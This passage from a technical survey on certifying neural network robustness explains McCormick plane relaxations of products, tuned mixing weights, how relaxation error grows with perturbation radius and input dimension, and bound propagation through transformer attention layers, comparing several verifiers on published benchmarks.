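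The mixing weights also affect the intermediate ranges, such as the range of w, whose ends appear in the planes for wv. If the verifier keeps one original plane on each side, the computed range of w is [−7, 5], whichever planes it keeps. Equal blends give [−3, 1], which is exact and a third as wide.

Tuning the ranges along with the other parameters can give a tighter bound than a full linear program whose ranges are fixed in advance, because narrower ranges can help more than extra planes. Let v lie in [0, 1], independently of x and y. A linear program that keeps all four planes for both products, but builds the planes for wv from the untuned range [−7, 5], gives a lower bound of about −4.67 on wv. With the tuned range, the low-corner plane for wv is −3v, which alone gives the true minimum of −3.

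It also takes more computation. Each intermediate range needs its own bounds, and the weights that suit the lower end of one range may not suit its upper end or the network's output. A verifier can keep a separate set of weights for each bound it computes, but this uses more memory and leaves more weights to optimise. Kern and colleagues recompute part of their relaxation for every neuron at every step, because the ranges can tighten each time.

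### Tuned bounds on attention networks

The GenBaB paper includes a test on three small self-attention networks, each with a single attention layer, that classify MNIST digits. Shi and colleagues took the networks from a 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues, who had bounded softmax with convex and concave functions instead of planes. Both verification methods were run on the same 500 test images with a perturbation radius of 0.02. The results below are for tuned bounds without splitting.

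| Network | Wei and colleagues | Tuned linear bounds | Most that could be proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 406 | 444 | 463 |
| Medium | 358 | 388 | 479 |
| Big | 206 | 176 | 482 |

Tuned bounds verified 38 more images on the small network and 30 more on the medium one, but 30 fewer on the big one. The paper says its methods outperform those of Wei and colleagues on all three networks, but on the big network that is true only with splitting.

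Another test in the paper shows what tuning adds to untuned bounds. For several networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Shi and colleagues discarded every image that untuned linear bounds could verify or for which an attack found a counterexample, so any proof on the remaining images that does not use splitting must come from tuning. On two LSTMs, tuning verified 16 and 9 of 100 images. On four vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, it verified 1 of 67, 3 of 92, 11 of 72 and 7 of 69. Tuning left most of the images unverified, though the selection had kept only hard cases.

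Neither test provides much evidence about the McCormick planes in particular, because the verifier tunes the parameters of every relaxation at once. An attention layer also contains exponentials and a division, and a vision transformer has ReLUs too. Better bounds on any of these could account for the extra proofs.

### Changing only the product planes

Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of the planes by starting from the 2020 verifier of Shi and colleagues, which uses fixed planes, and changing only the bounds on the products in the attention layers. One version, r-BuFFeT, chooses a plane by rule, and the other, o-BuFFeT, tunes a blend of planes.

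Both versions rest on an identity. If L is the low-corner plane and H the high-corner plane, then

max(L, H) = L + ReLU(H − L).

ReLU(z) has the lower bound kz for any slope k between 0 and 1. Substituting this bound into L + ReLU(H − L) gives L + k(H − L), which blends the two planes, with weight k on the high-corner plane. Choosing a McCormick plane is therefore the same problem as choosing the lower line for a ReLU, and methods for choosing the line can also be used to choose the plane.

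The rule in r-BuFFeT comes from DeepPoly. It computes the range of H − L and chooses the slope, 0 or 1, that leaves the smaller area between the ReLU and its bounds. If the range extends further below zero than above it, the rule picks slope 0 and keeps L. If it extends further above zero, the rule picks slope 1 and keeps H.

Over the box, H − L always ranges from exactly −W to W, so the two areas this rule compares are equal and it does not select a plane. This is the equal-volume result in another form. The formula that Liu and colleagues print for the range uses only the ends of the factors' ranges, so it always produces this tie, and their two cases cover only strict inequalities. A tighter range for H − L, perhaps from a backward pass, could break the tie. It is therefore unclear exactly why r-BuFFeT's results differed from those of the fixed planes in the experiment.

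The test covered ten models that classify the sentiment of reviews: transformers with one, two, three and six layers and the four-layer TinyBERT, each trained on two datasets, SST and Yelp. For each model, the test used 140 tasks to search for the largest distance that one word's vector could move without changing the verified answer.

With one layer, the three methods performed about equally. With six layers, the certified radius was up to 1.8 times the baseline for the rule and up to 3.6 times for tuned blends. On TinyBERT, the best improvement was about 2.7 times. These are the largest gains on individual tasks, not averages, but most tasks improved, and the advantage grew with depth. This is consistent with a tighter bound in an early layer narrowing the ranges in every later one.

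The rule did worse than the fixed planes on a few tasks, and tuning did worse on one, a three-layer Yelp case. Setting k = 0 reproduces the fixed planes exactly, so a perfect search could never do worse than them. But o-BuFFeT starts from random weights, and in one run that the authors plot, it took about 600 steps to match the baseline. They suggest starting from the baseline's weights in future work. If the verifier also kept the best bound it found for each radius it tested, tuning could not do worse than the fixed planes at that radius.

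### What each option costs

Liu and colleagues also report the average time per task, in seconds.

| Model | Fixed planes | Choice by rule | Tuned blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 |
| SST, 6 layers | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 |
| Yelp, 6 layers | 8.05 | 9.43 | 673.42 |
| SST, TinyBERT | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 |

Across all ten models, the rule took 1.1 to 1.7 times as long as the fixed planes, and tuning took 33.5 to 96.9 times as long. Each tuning step takes about as long as one run with the fixed planes, so the tuning ratio mostly depends on the number of steps. The ratio did not grow steadily with depth. It is sensible to try fixed planes first and tune only when they fail to prove the property, since tuning a bound that is already positive gains nothing.

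A full linear program is harder to place on this scale. For one product, it cannot improve on the best blend. In a deep network, it avoids the local maxima that can trap gradient ascent, but only for the ranges it starts with, and improving each range takes another run of the solver. Access to a solver can also be a problem. Shi and colleagues could not test the verifier VeriNet on their larger networks because it depends on a commercial solver whose vendor declined their request for an academic licence.

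*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) gives a propagation rule that handles extra linear constraints without such a solver. Each constraint has a nonnegative multiplier, which the verifier tunes alongside its other parameters. A mixing weight for a pair of McCormick planes works similarly, except that the two multipliers are scaled to add up to 1.

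Sometimes it is better to avoid bounding a product. The activation function Swish is x times the sigmoid of x, so both factors depend on the same variable. Kern and colleagues compared their method, SLiR, with α-CROWN, the tuned bound propagation inside α,β-CROWN, on 100 MNIST images. α-CROWN appears to build Swish from its elementary parts. It verified 34 images before tuning and 47 afterwards, while the total time rose from 9.8 to 3,959 seconds. SLiR bounds Swish directly as a function of one variable. It verified 76 images in 567 seconds before any tuning, and tuning added none.

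## How the error grows with the ranges and the number of terms

Tuning the blend of McCormick planes changes the tilt of the bound on a product, but not its error at the centre of the box. That error is always W/4, where W is the product of the widths of the two factors' ranges. The widths therefore limit what a verifier can prove with any choice of these planes. When both factors are linear in the network's input, we can calculate this limit by hand before running the verifier.

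### The square of the perturbation radius

Let x = a₁z₁ + … + a_d z_d + c, where z₁ to z_d are the network's inputs and each can move by ε in either direction. The width of x is 2εA, where A = |a₁| + … + |a_d|. If B is the same sum for y, then

W = (2εA)(2εB) = 4ε²AB.

The worst error is a quarter of this, ε²AB, if the verifier keeps both planes of a pair, and 4ε²AB if it keeps only one of the original planes. Either way, doubling ε quadruples the error. For small ε, the true change in the output usually grows only in proportion to ε, so the relaxation error is a small part of the total. It can make up most of the total when ε is larger.

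The planes already form the envelopes of xy on the box, so no other convex or concave bound there converges faster. *Convergence rate of McCormick relaxations* (Bompadre and Mitsos, 2011) similarly proves that, for every smooth nonlinear function, the worst error of such bounds cannot shrink faster than the square of the box's size.

### The number of inputs

The sums A and B depend on d, the number of inputs to each factor. Networks usually start training with random weights of variance 1/d, which keeps signals at a similar size from layer to layer. A typical weight then has size 1/√d, so the sizes of d weights add up to A = √d. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) uses this calculation to explain why small changes to many pixels can change a neuron's value so much. When two such factors are multiplied,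 each has width 2ε√d, and the worst two-plane error is ε²d.

For a perturbation radius of ε = 0.01 and 100 inputs, each factor has width 0.2 and the error is 0.01. With 10,000 inputs and the same radius, the width is 2 and the error is 1, which is 100 times larger.

These ranges are wide because many small shifts can add up, not because the bounds are loose. With 10,000 inputs that each move by 0.01 and have a weight of 0.01, each input can shift the factor by only 0.0001, but together they can shift it by 1 if they all push in the same direction. If the directions were random, most of the shifts would cancel and the factor would typically move by about 0.01, but a verifier has to cover the worst combination too.

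Here, d counts only the inputs that can change and that the factor depends on. A first-layer filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels of a colour photograph has d = 27, whatever the size of the photograph. Later layers combine many such patches. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, at the start of training, the sum of the absolute sensitivities of the training loss to all inputs grows as √d for a broad class of networks, including convolutional ones. In their experiments, this growth persisted after training, though stronger regularisation weakened it.

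The effect of the number of inputs also depends on how we measure the perturbation. If ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of each coordinate, a factor's width is 2ε times the Euclidean length of its weight vector. That length is 1 when d weights have size 1/√d, so for a fixed ε the width doesn't depend on the number of inputs. But a change of ε in every coordinate has Euclidean length ε√d. As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out, a Euclidean radius that allows the same change per pixel must grow with √d, and the width then grows with √d too.

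### Comparison with ReLU

A ReLU adds error only if it is unstable, meaning its input range [l, u] contains numbers on both sides of 0. The gap between the function and its upper line is largest at 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l). *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) proves this and shows that no other upper line has a smaller worst error. Since −l and u add up to the width w, their product is at most w²/4, so the error is at most w/4, which it reaches when 0 is in the middle of the range.

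When both factors of a product have ranges of width w, the corresponding error is w²/4. The product therefore adds less error than the ReLU when w is below 1 and more when w is above 1. The table uses ε = 0.01, weights of size 1/√d, and a ReLU input range centered at 0.

| Inputs | Width | ReLU, upper line | Product, both planes | Product, one original plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
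| 625 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 2,500 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |

With one original plane, the product's error is w², and the width at which it equals the ReLU's w/4 falls to 0.25. The ReLU's error on the lower side can also be larger than the table shows. A lower line through the origin with slope u/(u − l) has the same worst error as the upper line, but DeepPoly chooses between slopes 0 and 1, and its error can reach w/2.

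The comparison assumes that later layers multiply both results by weights of similar size. It also leaves out stable ReLUs, which add no error. As ε shrinks, a ReLU whose input is not exactly 0 at the unperturbed point eventually becomes stable. A product's error, by contrast, disappears only when one factor becomes constant. When ε is small, most of the error in the bounds can therefore still come from the products if a network has many of them and few unstable ReLUs.

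### Factors that carry errors of their own

Deeper in a network, the factors are rarely exact linear functions of the input. The verifier has linear bounds on them, and the errors in those bounds pass into the product. Suppose the bounds on x are off by at most e_x and those on y by at most e_y. Substituting them into the plane l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y gives a total error of at most

w_x w_y + |l_y| e_x + |l_x| e_y,

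where w_x and w_y are the widths. Unlike the plane's own error, the last two parts depend on where the box is. If l_y is 50, an error of 0.01 in x adds up to 0.5 to the error of the product, however narrow the two ranges are.

Bompadre and Mitsos use the same decomposition to find the rate for a product. If the errors in both factors shrink with the square of the box's size, so does the error of the product. If the error in either factor shrinks only in proportion to the size, the result for the product is no better than proportional. The errors in the ranges need to shrink only in proportion to the box's size for the rate to be quadratic. If the ranges for both factors are always twice as wide as necessary, the error still grows quadratically, but the planes' own error is four times larger.

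The product (1 + z)(1 − z), for z in [−ε, ε], illustrates the slower rate. It equals 1 − z², so its true range is [1 − ε², 1]. If both factors are replaced by their constant bounds, the planes give a range no tighter than the interval rule's, [(1 − ε)², (1 + ε)²]. If the factors are kept as linear functions of z, both lower planes equal 1 − ε², and the average of the two upper planes is 1 + ε².

| ε | True range | Factors replaced by constants | Factors kept linear |
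|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | [0.99, 1] | [0.81, 1.21] | [0.99, 1.01] |
| 0.01 | [0.9999, 1] | [0.9801, 1.0201] | [0.9999, 1.0001] |

Reducing ε tenfold makes the excess at the upper end about 10 times smaller with constants and 100 times smaller with linear factors. An unstable ReLU has a similar effect to the constants, because its error is proportional to the width of its input range. If the ReLU's output is a factor in a product, the product's error can be proportional to ε while the ReLU remains unstable.

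### Estimating the largest radius

Most layers add up many products. To bound an attention score, for example, Liu and colleagues bound the product of each pair of coordinates separately and then add the bounds. We can estimate the total error for an output of the form

F = c₁x₁y₁ + … + c_n x_n y_n + linear terms,

where every factor is an exact linear function of the input. At the unperturbed input, every factor is in the middle of its range, so every product has its worst two-plane error at the same point. The errors add up without cancelling. A product with a negative coefficient needs an upper plane, but the error at the centre is the same. If F₀ is the output at the unperturbed input, the verifier's lower bound can be no higher than

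F₀ − ε²S, where S = |c₁|A₁B₁ + … + |c_n|A_nB_n.

This holds for every choice of mixing weights, so unless ε is below √(F₀/S), we cannot prove with these planes that F is positive.

Suppose F₀ = 1 and there are 64 products with coefficient 1, each with 100 inputs per factor and weights of size 0.1. Then A and B are 10 for every product, S is 6,400, and ε must be below 1/80 (0.0125). With 10,000 inputs per factor and weights of size 0.01, the limit falls to 0.00125. Quadrupling the number of products halves the limit.

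The actual certified radius is usually smaller, because the output also changes as the input moves away from the centre. But the same sum also guarantees that, with the best mixing weights, the verifier's bound is at most ε²S below the true minimum. In the example with 100 inputs, ε²S is 0.64 when ε = 0.01. Verification with the best weights is then certain to succeed if the true minimum of F is above 0.64, and certain to fail if F₀ is below 0.64. In other cases, we have to run the verifier to find out.

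### Variables that appear more than once

The planes for a product ignore any dependence between its factors, so the bounds are loosest when both factors are the same variable. For x times x with x in [−1, 1], the lower planes become −2x − 1 and 2x − 1. Both equal −1 at x = 0, where the true value is 0. Every blend of the two planes also equals −1 there, so tuning the blend cannot tighten the bound at that point.

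On any range [l, u], these two planes are the tangents to x² at l and u. They cross at the midpoint, w²/4 below the curve. A verifier that recognises the square can instead use the tangent at any other point. On [−1, 1], the tangent at 0 is the constant 0, which gives the exact minimum. It is therefore worth checking that a program does not apply its general product rule to x².

A similar loss occurs between terms. Let x and y both lie in [0, 1], and consider

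xy + x(1 − y).

The sum xy + x(1 − y) is always x. If the verifier bounds the two products separately, the upper planes for xy are x and y, and those for x(1 − y) are x and 1 − y. At x = y = 1/2, all four planes equal 1/2, so the bounds allow a sum as high as 1, while the true sum is 1/2. The lower planes allow a sum as low as 0 at the same point.

This affects the proof if another part of the network subtracts x. The expression xy + x(1 − y) − x is always 0, but the verifier cannot prove that it stays below 0.5 with any choice of upper planes. The loss disappears if the network's graph computes x(1 − y) as x − xy and reuses the same node for xy. The two coefficients of that node then cancel before the verifier relaxes the product.

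In this example, y and 1 − y are nonnegative weights that add up to 1. *Convexification of bilinear terms over network polytopes* (2023) studies products of network flows and weights with this kind of restriction, and notes that the McCormick relaxation often bounds these products poorly. The planes for each product use only the range of its own weight, not the limit on the weights' total.

### How much a sum can lose

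Even when all the variables are independent, bounding a sum one product at a time can be looser than bounding the whole sum. We can measure the loss as the ratio of two gaps at the same point. The term-by-term gap is the distance between the upper and lower bounds when the verifier keeps all four planes for every product and adds the results. The envelope gap is the distance between the concave and convex envelopes of the whole sum. The ratio is 1 when bounding the terms separately loses nothing.

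Luedtke, Namazifar and Linderoth, in *Some Results on the Strength of Relaxations of Multilinear Functions*, give a small example with a ratio of 2. With four variables in [0, 1], take

x₁y₁ − x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + x₂y₂.

At the centre, where every variable is 1/2, the planes bound each product between 0 and 1/2. Adding the bounds term by term gives a lower bound of −1/2 and an upper bound of 3/2, a gap of 2. The envelopes of the whole sum at the same point are 0 and 1, a gap of 1.

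The envelopes at the centre can be found by dividing the variables into two groups. One corner has the first group at 1 and the second at 0, another has these values swapped, and the centre is their midpoint. The product of two variables in the same group is 1 at one corner and 0 at the other, while the product of two variables in different groups is 0 at both. The average of the sum over the two corners is therefore half the total coefficient of the products within groups. In the example, the groups {x₁, y₁} and {x₂, y₂} give (1 + 1)/2 = 1, while {x₁, y₂} and {x₂, y₁} give (−1 + 1)/2 = 0. *Bounding the gap between the McCormick relaxation and the convex hull* (Boland, Dey and colleagues, 2015) proves that the largest and smallest of these averages over all groupings are exactly the upper and lower envelopes at the centre.

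The term-by-term upper bound corresponds to putting every pair with a positive coefficient in the same group and every pair with a negative coefficient in different groups. Usually no grouping can do this for all pairs. In the example, keeping the three positive pairs together puts all four variables in one group, but x₁ and y₂ have a negative coefficient and should be in different groups.

If all the coefficients are positive, the conflicts are limited, and Luedtke and colleagues prove that the ratio is always below 2. With mixed signs, they prove only that it is at most n, the number of variables, and leave open whether a constant bound exists.

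Boland and colleagues showed that the ratio of the term-by-term gap to the envelope gap can grow without limit as the number of variables increases. They considered a sum containing the product of every pair of n variables, with each coefficient chosen at random as 1 or −1. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 products adds 1/2 to the term-by-term gap at the centre, for a total of n(n − 1)/4. The envelope gap is much smaller because the random signs mostly cancel for any grouping of the variables. The envelope gap is at most 0.6n^(3/2) with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows. For n = 1,000, the term-by-term gap is 249,750 and the envelope gap is almost certainly below 19,000.

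The table gives the results for the ratio. The lower limits apply at the centre of the box.

| Sum of products of n variables | Ratio of term-by-term gap to envelope gap |
|---|---|
| All coefficients positive | Below 2 |
| Any coefficients | At most n, and at most 600√n |
| Every pair, random signs | At least √n/4, with probability approaching 1 |
| Two equal groups, every pair across them, random signs | At least √n/8, with probability approaching 1 |
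| Every pair, signs from an explicit rule, n ≥ 18 | At least √n/3 |

The worst ratio therefore grows as √n, but the constants are far apart. The limit of 600√n is smaller than the older limit of n only when n exceeds 360,000, so the older result is still the stronger guarantee for most layers. Luedtke and colleagues generated 4,000 random patterns of products with seven variables. With mixed signs, the largest ratio they found was 3, below the limit of 7. The average of each function's worst ratio rose from 1.09 when 20–30% of the possible pairs appeared in the sum to 2.26 when more than 90% did.

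These theorems assume that the variables range independently over [0, 1] and that no variable is multiplied by itself. The results extend to other finite ranges because rescaling a variable changes only the coefficients and adds linear terms, which leave both gaps unchanged. The theorems also assume that the relaxation keeps all four planes. A verifier that keeps one plane on each side can have a larger gap away from the centre.

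For a dot product, x₁y₁ + … + x_n y_n, with 2n independent variables, the ratio is exactly 1. Boland and colleagues give the general condition using a graph with a point for each variable and a line for each product. Bounding the terms separately loses no tightness if and only if every closed loop in the graph has an even number of products with positive coefficients and an even number with negative coefficients. The graph of a dot product has no loops, so it meets the condition whatever the signs of the coefficients.

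This result does not carry over directly to a network in which the factors share inputs. Let z₁ to z₄ lie in [−1, 1], and consider

(z₁ + z₂)(z₃ + z₄) − (z₁ − z₂)(z₃ − z₄).

The expression (z₁ + z₂)(z₃ + z₄) − (z₁ − z₂)(z₃ − z₄), with each variable in [−1, 1], has the form of a dot product with two terms. Each factor has width 4, so each product has an error of 16/4 = 4 at the centre, and the lower bound there is −8. Multiplying out the brackets leaves 2z₁z₄ + 2z₂z₃, in which every variable appears once. Each remaining product has an error of 1, doubled by its coefficient, so the lower bound at the centre is −4, the true minimum of the expression. In larger layers, multiplying out can create many more products to bound, because a product of two factors with d separate inputs each can expand into d² products.

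## Bounding dot products in attention layers

A difference of two products with shared inputs, like the one above, is a small version of what a transformer computes hundreds of thousands of times per sentence. The transformer's attention layers pass information between words, mostly through dot products in which both factors vary.

### Where the product terms are

A transformer represents each word as a vector. An attention layer multiplies this vector by fixed weights to get three new vectors, called the query, key and value. The score between words i and j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by √d, where d is the number of coordinates in each of these two vectors. Softmax turns the scores of word i into positive weights that sum to 1. The layer's output for word i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

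Queries, keys and values are linear in the layer's input, so they need no relaxation. Products occur when the layer multiplies query coordinates by key coordinates and attention weights by value coordinates. Softmax adds a smaller number of products because it divides one varying quantity by another.

A sentence of 32 words with 256 coordinates per vector needs 32 × 32 × 256 = 262,144 multiplications for the scores and as many again for the outputs. If only one word can change, few of these are product terms in the first layer. Both factors vary only in the score between the changed word and itself, which gives 256 product terms. Only the changed word's value vector varies, so the outputs add 32 × 256 = 8,192 product terms. Every first-layer output depends on the changed word, so from the second layer onwards all 524,288 multiplications are product terms.

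### One score, step by step

The procedure that Shi and colleagues introduced in 2020 bounds a score in four steps:

1. Compute the range of every query and key coordinate from its linear bounds.
2. Choose one lower and one upper plane for each coordinate product.
3. Replace the query and key coordinates in each plane with their own linear bounds, following the sign rule.
4. Add the results over all coordinates and divide by √d.

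For a query and key with two coordinates each, the attention score before scaling is s = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂. The inputs z₁ and z₂ lie in [−1, 1]. Three of the four factors are exactly linear in the inputs, and the fourth has passed through a ReLU in an earlier layer.

| Factor | Lower linear bound | Upper linear bound | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ | z₁ + 2 | z₁ + 2 | [1, 3] |
| k₁ | z₂ + 1 | z₂ + 1 | [0, 2] |
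| q₂ | z₁ − 2 | z₁ − 2 | [−3, −1] |
| k₂ = max(0, z₂) | 0 | 0.5z₂ + 0.5 | [0, 1] |

The low-corner planes are q₁k₁ ≥ k₁ and q₂k₂ ≥ −3k₂. Since k₂ has a negative coefficient, the sign rule calls for its upper bound. Adding the two products gives

s ≥ (z₂ + 1) − 3(0.5z₂ + 0.5) = −0.5z₂ − 0.5,

which is at least −1. That is the true minimum. Intervals give −3, because they combine the smallest q₁k₁, which needs z₂ = −1, with the smallest q₂k₂, which needs z₂ = 1.

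The upper bound is worse. The fixed upper planes of Shi and colleagues are q₁k₁ ≤ 2q₁ + k₁ − 2 and q₂k₂ ≤ q₂ − 3k₂ + 3. Because k₂ has a negative coefficient, the verifier replaces it with its lower bound, 0, and the sum becomes 3z₁ + z₂ + 4, which can reach 8. Interval arithmetic gives 6, and the true maximum is 5. Switching the second product to its other upper plane, −k₂, lowers the bound to 6. If the verifier also uses the line z₂ instead of 0 as the lower bound on k₂, the result is 2z₁ + 3, which is at most 5.

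The verifier then propagates the linear bounds on the scores through softmax, using the earlier method for division. The weighted sum of values is another dot product, so the verifier bounds it with the same four steps, which don't use the constraint that the weights sum to 1.

### Forward through attention, backward elsewhere

A backward pass requires a lot of computation in a transformer because attention connects every word to every other word. For n words and m sub-layers, a fully backward method computes on the order of m²n² coefficient matrices.

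Shi and colleagues reduced this to m²n by computing bounds forward at attention layers and backward through the others. At each attention layer, the verifier stores linear bounds on each output in terms of the changed words' original vectors. A backward pass from a later layer stops at the nearest attention layer and substitutes the stored bounds, which gives bounds in terms of the input. The layers between attention layers process each word separately, so the backward pass doesn't need to track pairs of words. The reduction depends on few words changing, because the stored bounds need coefficients for each changed word.

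Forward bounds are looser because the verifier fixes them without accounting for how later layers combine the outputs. If the same nonlinear term enters two outputs and a later layer subtracts one from the other, a backward pass can cancel the term exactly, whereas a forward pass has already replaced it with bounds.

Shi and colleagues measured the trade-off on models with hidden layers a quarter of the usual size. The table gives average certified radii in the maximum norm for changes to one word.

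| Method | Yelp radius | Yelp time (s) | SST radius | SST time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 0.084 | 12.6 | 0.050 | 14.6 |
| Backward only | 0.136 | 143.9 | 0.061 | 181.3 |
| Combined | 0.136 | 26.4 | 0.061 | 24.3 |

The combined method lost almost nothing here. But the paper's models had at most three layers, and each attention layer adds another set of stored bounds.

### What the first transformer verifier could prove

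The main experiments in the 2020 paper used transformers with one, two or three layers, trained from scratch to classify the sentiment of reviews. For each setting, Shi and colleagues took ten correctly classified test sentences of at most 32 words, changed each word in turn, and searched for the largest radius they could certify.

Layer normalisation usually subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Shi and colleagues also simplified their models by removing the division, which made the bounds tighter and left accuracy about the same. They did not attempt pretrained models such as BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly.

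For comparison, they searched the whole vocabulary for the closest replacement word that changed the prediction. The true safe radius cannot exceed the distance to that word. The table gives averages in the maximum norm.

| Layers | Yelp, intervals | Yelp, planes | Yelp, closest harmful word | SST, planes | SST, closest harmful word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.043 | 0.155 | 0.036 | 0.111 |
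| 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.013 | 0.161 | 0.024 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.006 | 0.187 | 0.014 | 0.101 |

With three layers, the planes certified a radius millions of times larger than intervals did. But the radius on Yelp was seven times smaller with three layers than with one, even though the closest harmful word was slightly farther away. This suggests that most of the drop came from looser bounds rather than more fragile models. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a harmful point that is not a word could lie much closer.

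A certified radius also has limited meaning for text because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a small ball around a word's vector may contain few or no meaningful words.

The radii do carry information about the models, however. On 100 SST sentences, Shi and colleagues picked the word with the smallest certified radius, after dividing each radius by the length of the word's vector. Human ratings of these words were on average 0.57 away from neutral, out of a maximum of 2, compared with 0.47 for words chosen by the size of the gradient. For the words with the largest radii, the average was 0.01, compared with 0.40 for the gradient method. The radii would not separate words this well if they mostly reflected random looseness in the bounds.

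### Multiplying zonotopes

*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepT, a verifier that uses zonotopes instead of separate lower and upper planes. A zonotope represents each quantity as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols, which are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. All quantities share the same symbols, so any sum of quantities is exact. For example, x = 1 + 2e₁ and y = 1 + e₂ cover the box used in earlier sections, with x in [−1, 3] and y in [0, 2].

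To multiply two zonotopes, expand the brackets:

xy = 1 + 2e₁ + e₂ + 2e₁e₂.

The constant and linear parts stay as they are. The quadratic part, 2e₁e₂, lies in [−2, 2], so the verifier replaces it with 2e₃, where e₃ is a new noise symbol. This bounds the product by [−4, 6], which is looser than the [−2, 6] given by the interval rule.

The result is the same as blending each pair of McCormick planes equally. The linear part 1 + 2e₁ + e₂ equals x + y − 1, and subtracting 2 gives x + y − 3, which is the lower blend with α = ½. For a single product of independent factors, a zonotope therefore uses fixed mixing weights, and tuned planes are at least as good.

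Dot products are different because the verifier can add up the quadratic parts of all the coordinate products before bounding them. In the example that closed the previous section, the inputs lie in [−1, 1], so they can serve as noise symbols. The quadratic terms that the two products share cancel, and the verifier gets the exact lower bound of −4, whereas separate planes give −8 at best. Bounds on squares also improve because a squared symbol lies in [0, 1], not [−1, 1], so a zonotope can bound x times x exactly on [−1, 1].

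With 1,000 noise symbols, collecting the quadratic parts of each score means adding up about 500,000 pairs. Bounding each coordinate product separately takes less computation but loses the cancellation between products. Every approximated result also adds a symbol, so the verifier occasionally has to merge symbols, which discards some of the shared dependence.

The other restriction is that a zonotope's lower and upper bounds are parallel. For a ReLU on [−2, 2], the upper line 0.5a + 1 forces the lower line to be 0.5a, which falls to −1 at a = −2 even though the ReLU is never negative. Linear bounds with separate slopes could use 0 as the lower bound.

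DeepT extends the ordinary zonotope by limiting the combined size of a group of symbols, so it can represent a perturbation measured by Euclidean length. Bonaert and colleagues report average certified radii 28 times larger than the previous best. *GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for both methods on Yelp models of width 128, but from separate experiments that may not have used the same sentences.

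| Layers | Norm | Radius, forward-backward planes | Radius, DeepT | Time, planes (s) | Time, DeepT (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Euclidean | 0.137 | 0.194 | 5.6 | 24.1 |
| 3 | Maximum | 0.015 | 0.021 | 5.6 | 24.2 |
| 6 | Euclidean | 0.0056 | 0.088 | 26.8 | 48.4 |
| 6 | Maximum | 0.00058 | 0.011 | 23.0 | 49.9 |

DeepT's radius was 1.4 times larger with three layers and 16 to 19 times larger with six. In contrast, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) claim in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that DeepT is faster than backward propagation but does not verify more.

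The two accounts may differ because they refer to different versions of the older method. Zhang and colleagues tested the combined scheme, which propagates bounds forward through attention, while Huang and colleagues describe a baseline that propagates them backward through every layer. If so, much of DeepT's advantage in deep networks comes from avoiding the stored forward bounds, and less from how it multiplies.

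### Better planes for the same products

The fixed planes can also be improved without changing the rest of the method. Huang and colleagues tuned the blend of each pair, as Liu and colleagues did, and compared this with a second family of planes. They derived the second family from a curved lower bound. With midpoints m_x and m_y and half-widths h_x and h_y, it is

xy ≥ xy + (h_y/2h_x)(x − m_x)² + (h_x/2h_y)(y − m_y)² − h_x h_y.

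The right side is convex and equals xy at all four corners of the box. Its mean error is W/6, halfway between the error from using both planes together (W/12) and the error from using only one (W/4). Any plane tangent to it is a sound linear bound, and the verifier can tune the point of tangency.

These tangents offer no better choice of bounds than blends do. With the contact point at the centre, the tangent is the equal blend. As the point moves away, the tangent keeps the slope of some blend but lies below it, and the gap reaches W/8 when the tangent is parallel to one of the original planes. On the example box, one tangent is −y − 1, which is looser than the sound bound −y.

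The experiments agree. Huang and colleagues tested 60 combinations of sentence and changed word from Yelp and 50 from SST, on models with up to three layers and in three norms. Blends had a larger average radius than tangents in all 18 settings. They also beat the fixed planes on average every time, though sometimes by very little:

| Model | Fixed planes | Tuned tangents | Tuned blends |
|---|---|---|---|
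| Yelp, 1 layer | 0.0262 | 0.0269 | 0.0275 |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 0.0103 | 0.0107 | 0.0112 |
| SST, 1 layer | 0.0346 | 0.0320 | 0.0348 |
| SST, 3 layers | 0.0204 | 0.0205 | 0.0210 |

These radii are in the maximum norm. With three layers, tuned blends increased the radii by about 9% on Yelp and 3% on SST, but took up to 100 seconds per query, compared with 21 for the fixed planes.

These averages are far below the best cases that Liu and colleagues found on six-layer models. In a smaller test on a three-layer SST model, they kept the radius fixed and measured how much the lower bound on the margin rose. The average gain was 0.46% after 100 tuning steps starting from the fixed planes.

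In the same test, replacing only the softmax bounds with those of Wei and colleagues gained 1.18%, and changing the dot product bounds as well brought the total gain to 1.61%. This total is close to the sum of the separate gains, so the two methods seem to remove different errors. Changing the softmax bounds helped more, at least on this model.

### Treating softmax as one function

GaLileo leaves the dot products alone and tightens softmax. Shi and colleagues bound the exponentials, their sum, its reciprocal and a product one after another, and each step starts from ranges that the previous steps have widened. Zhang and colleagues bound the final weight directly as a function of all n scores,

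weight of word i = 1 / (sum over j of exp(v_j − v_i)),

where v_j is the score of word j. This removes the product term inside softmax altogether.

The weight rises with the word's own score and falls with every other score, so it is smallest at one known corner of the box of scores. GaLileo's lower plane passes through that corner. For each score, the plane's slope is the smaller of two values: the slope of the weight at the corner, and the slope of the straight line from the corner to the other end of that score's range, with the other scores held fixed. Each slope is computed separately, so the work grows with n but not exponentially.

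Zhang and colleagues report radii up to 3.24 times as large as those from the forward-backward planes, in similar time. The largest ratio in their main table is 2.91, for a six-layer Yelp model of width 512. The gain for three-layer SST models was between 0 and 9%.

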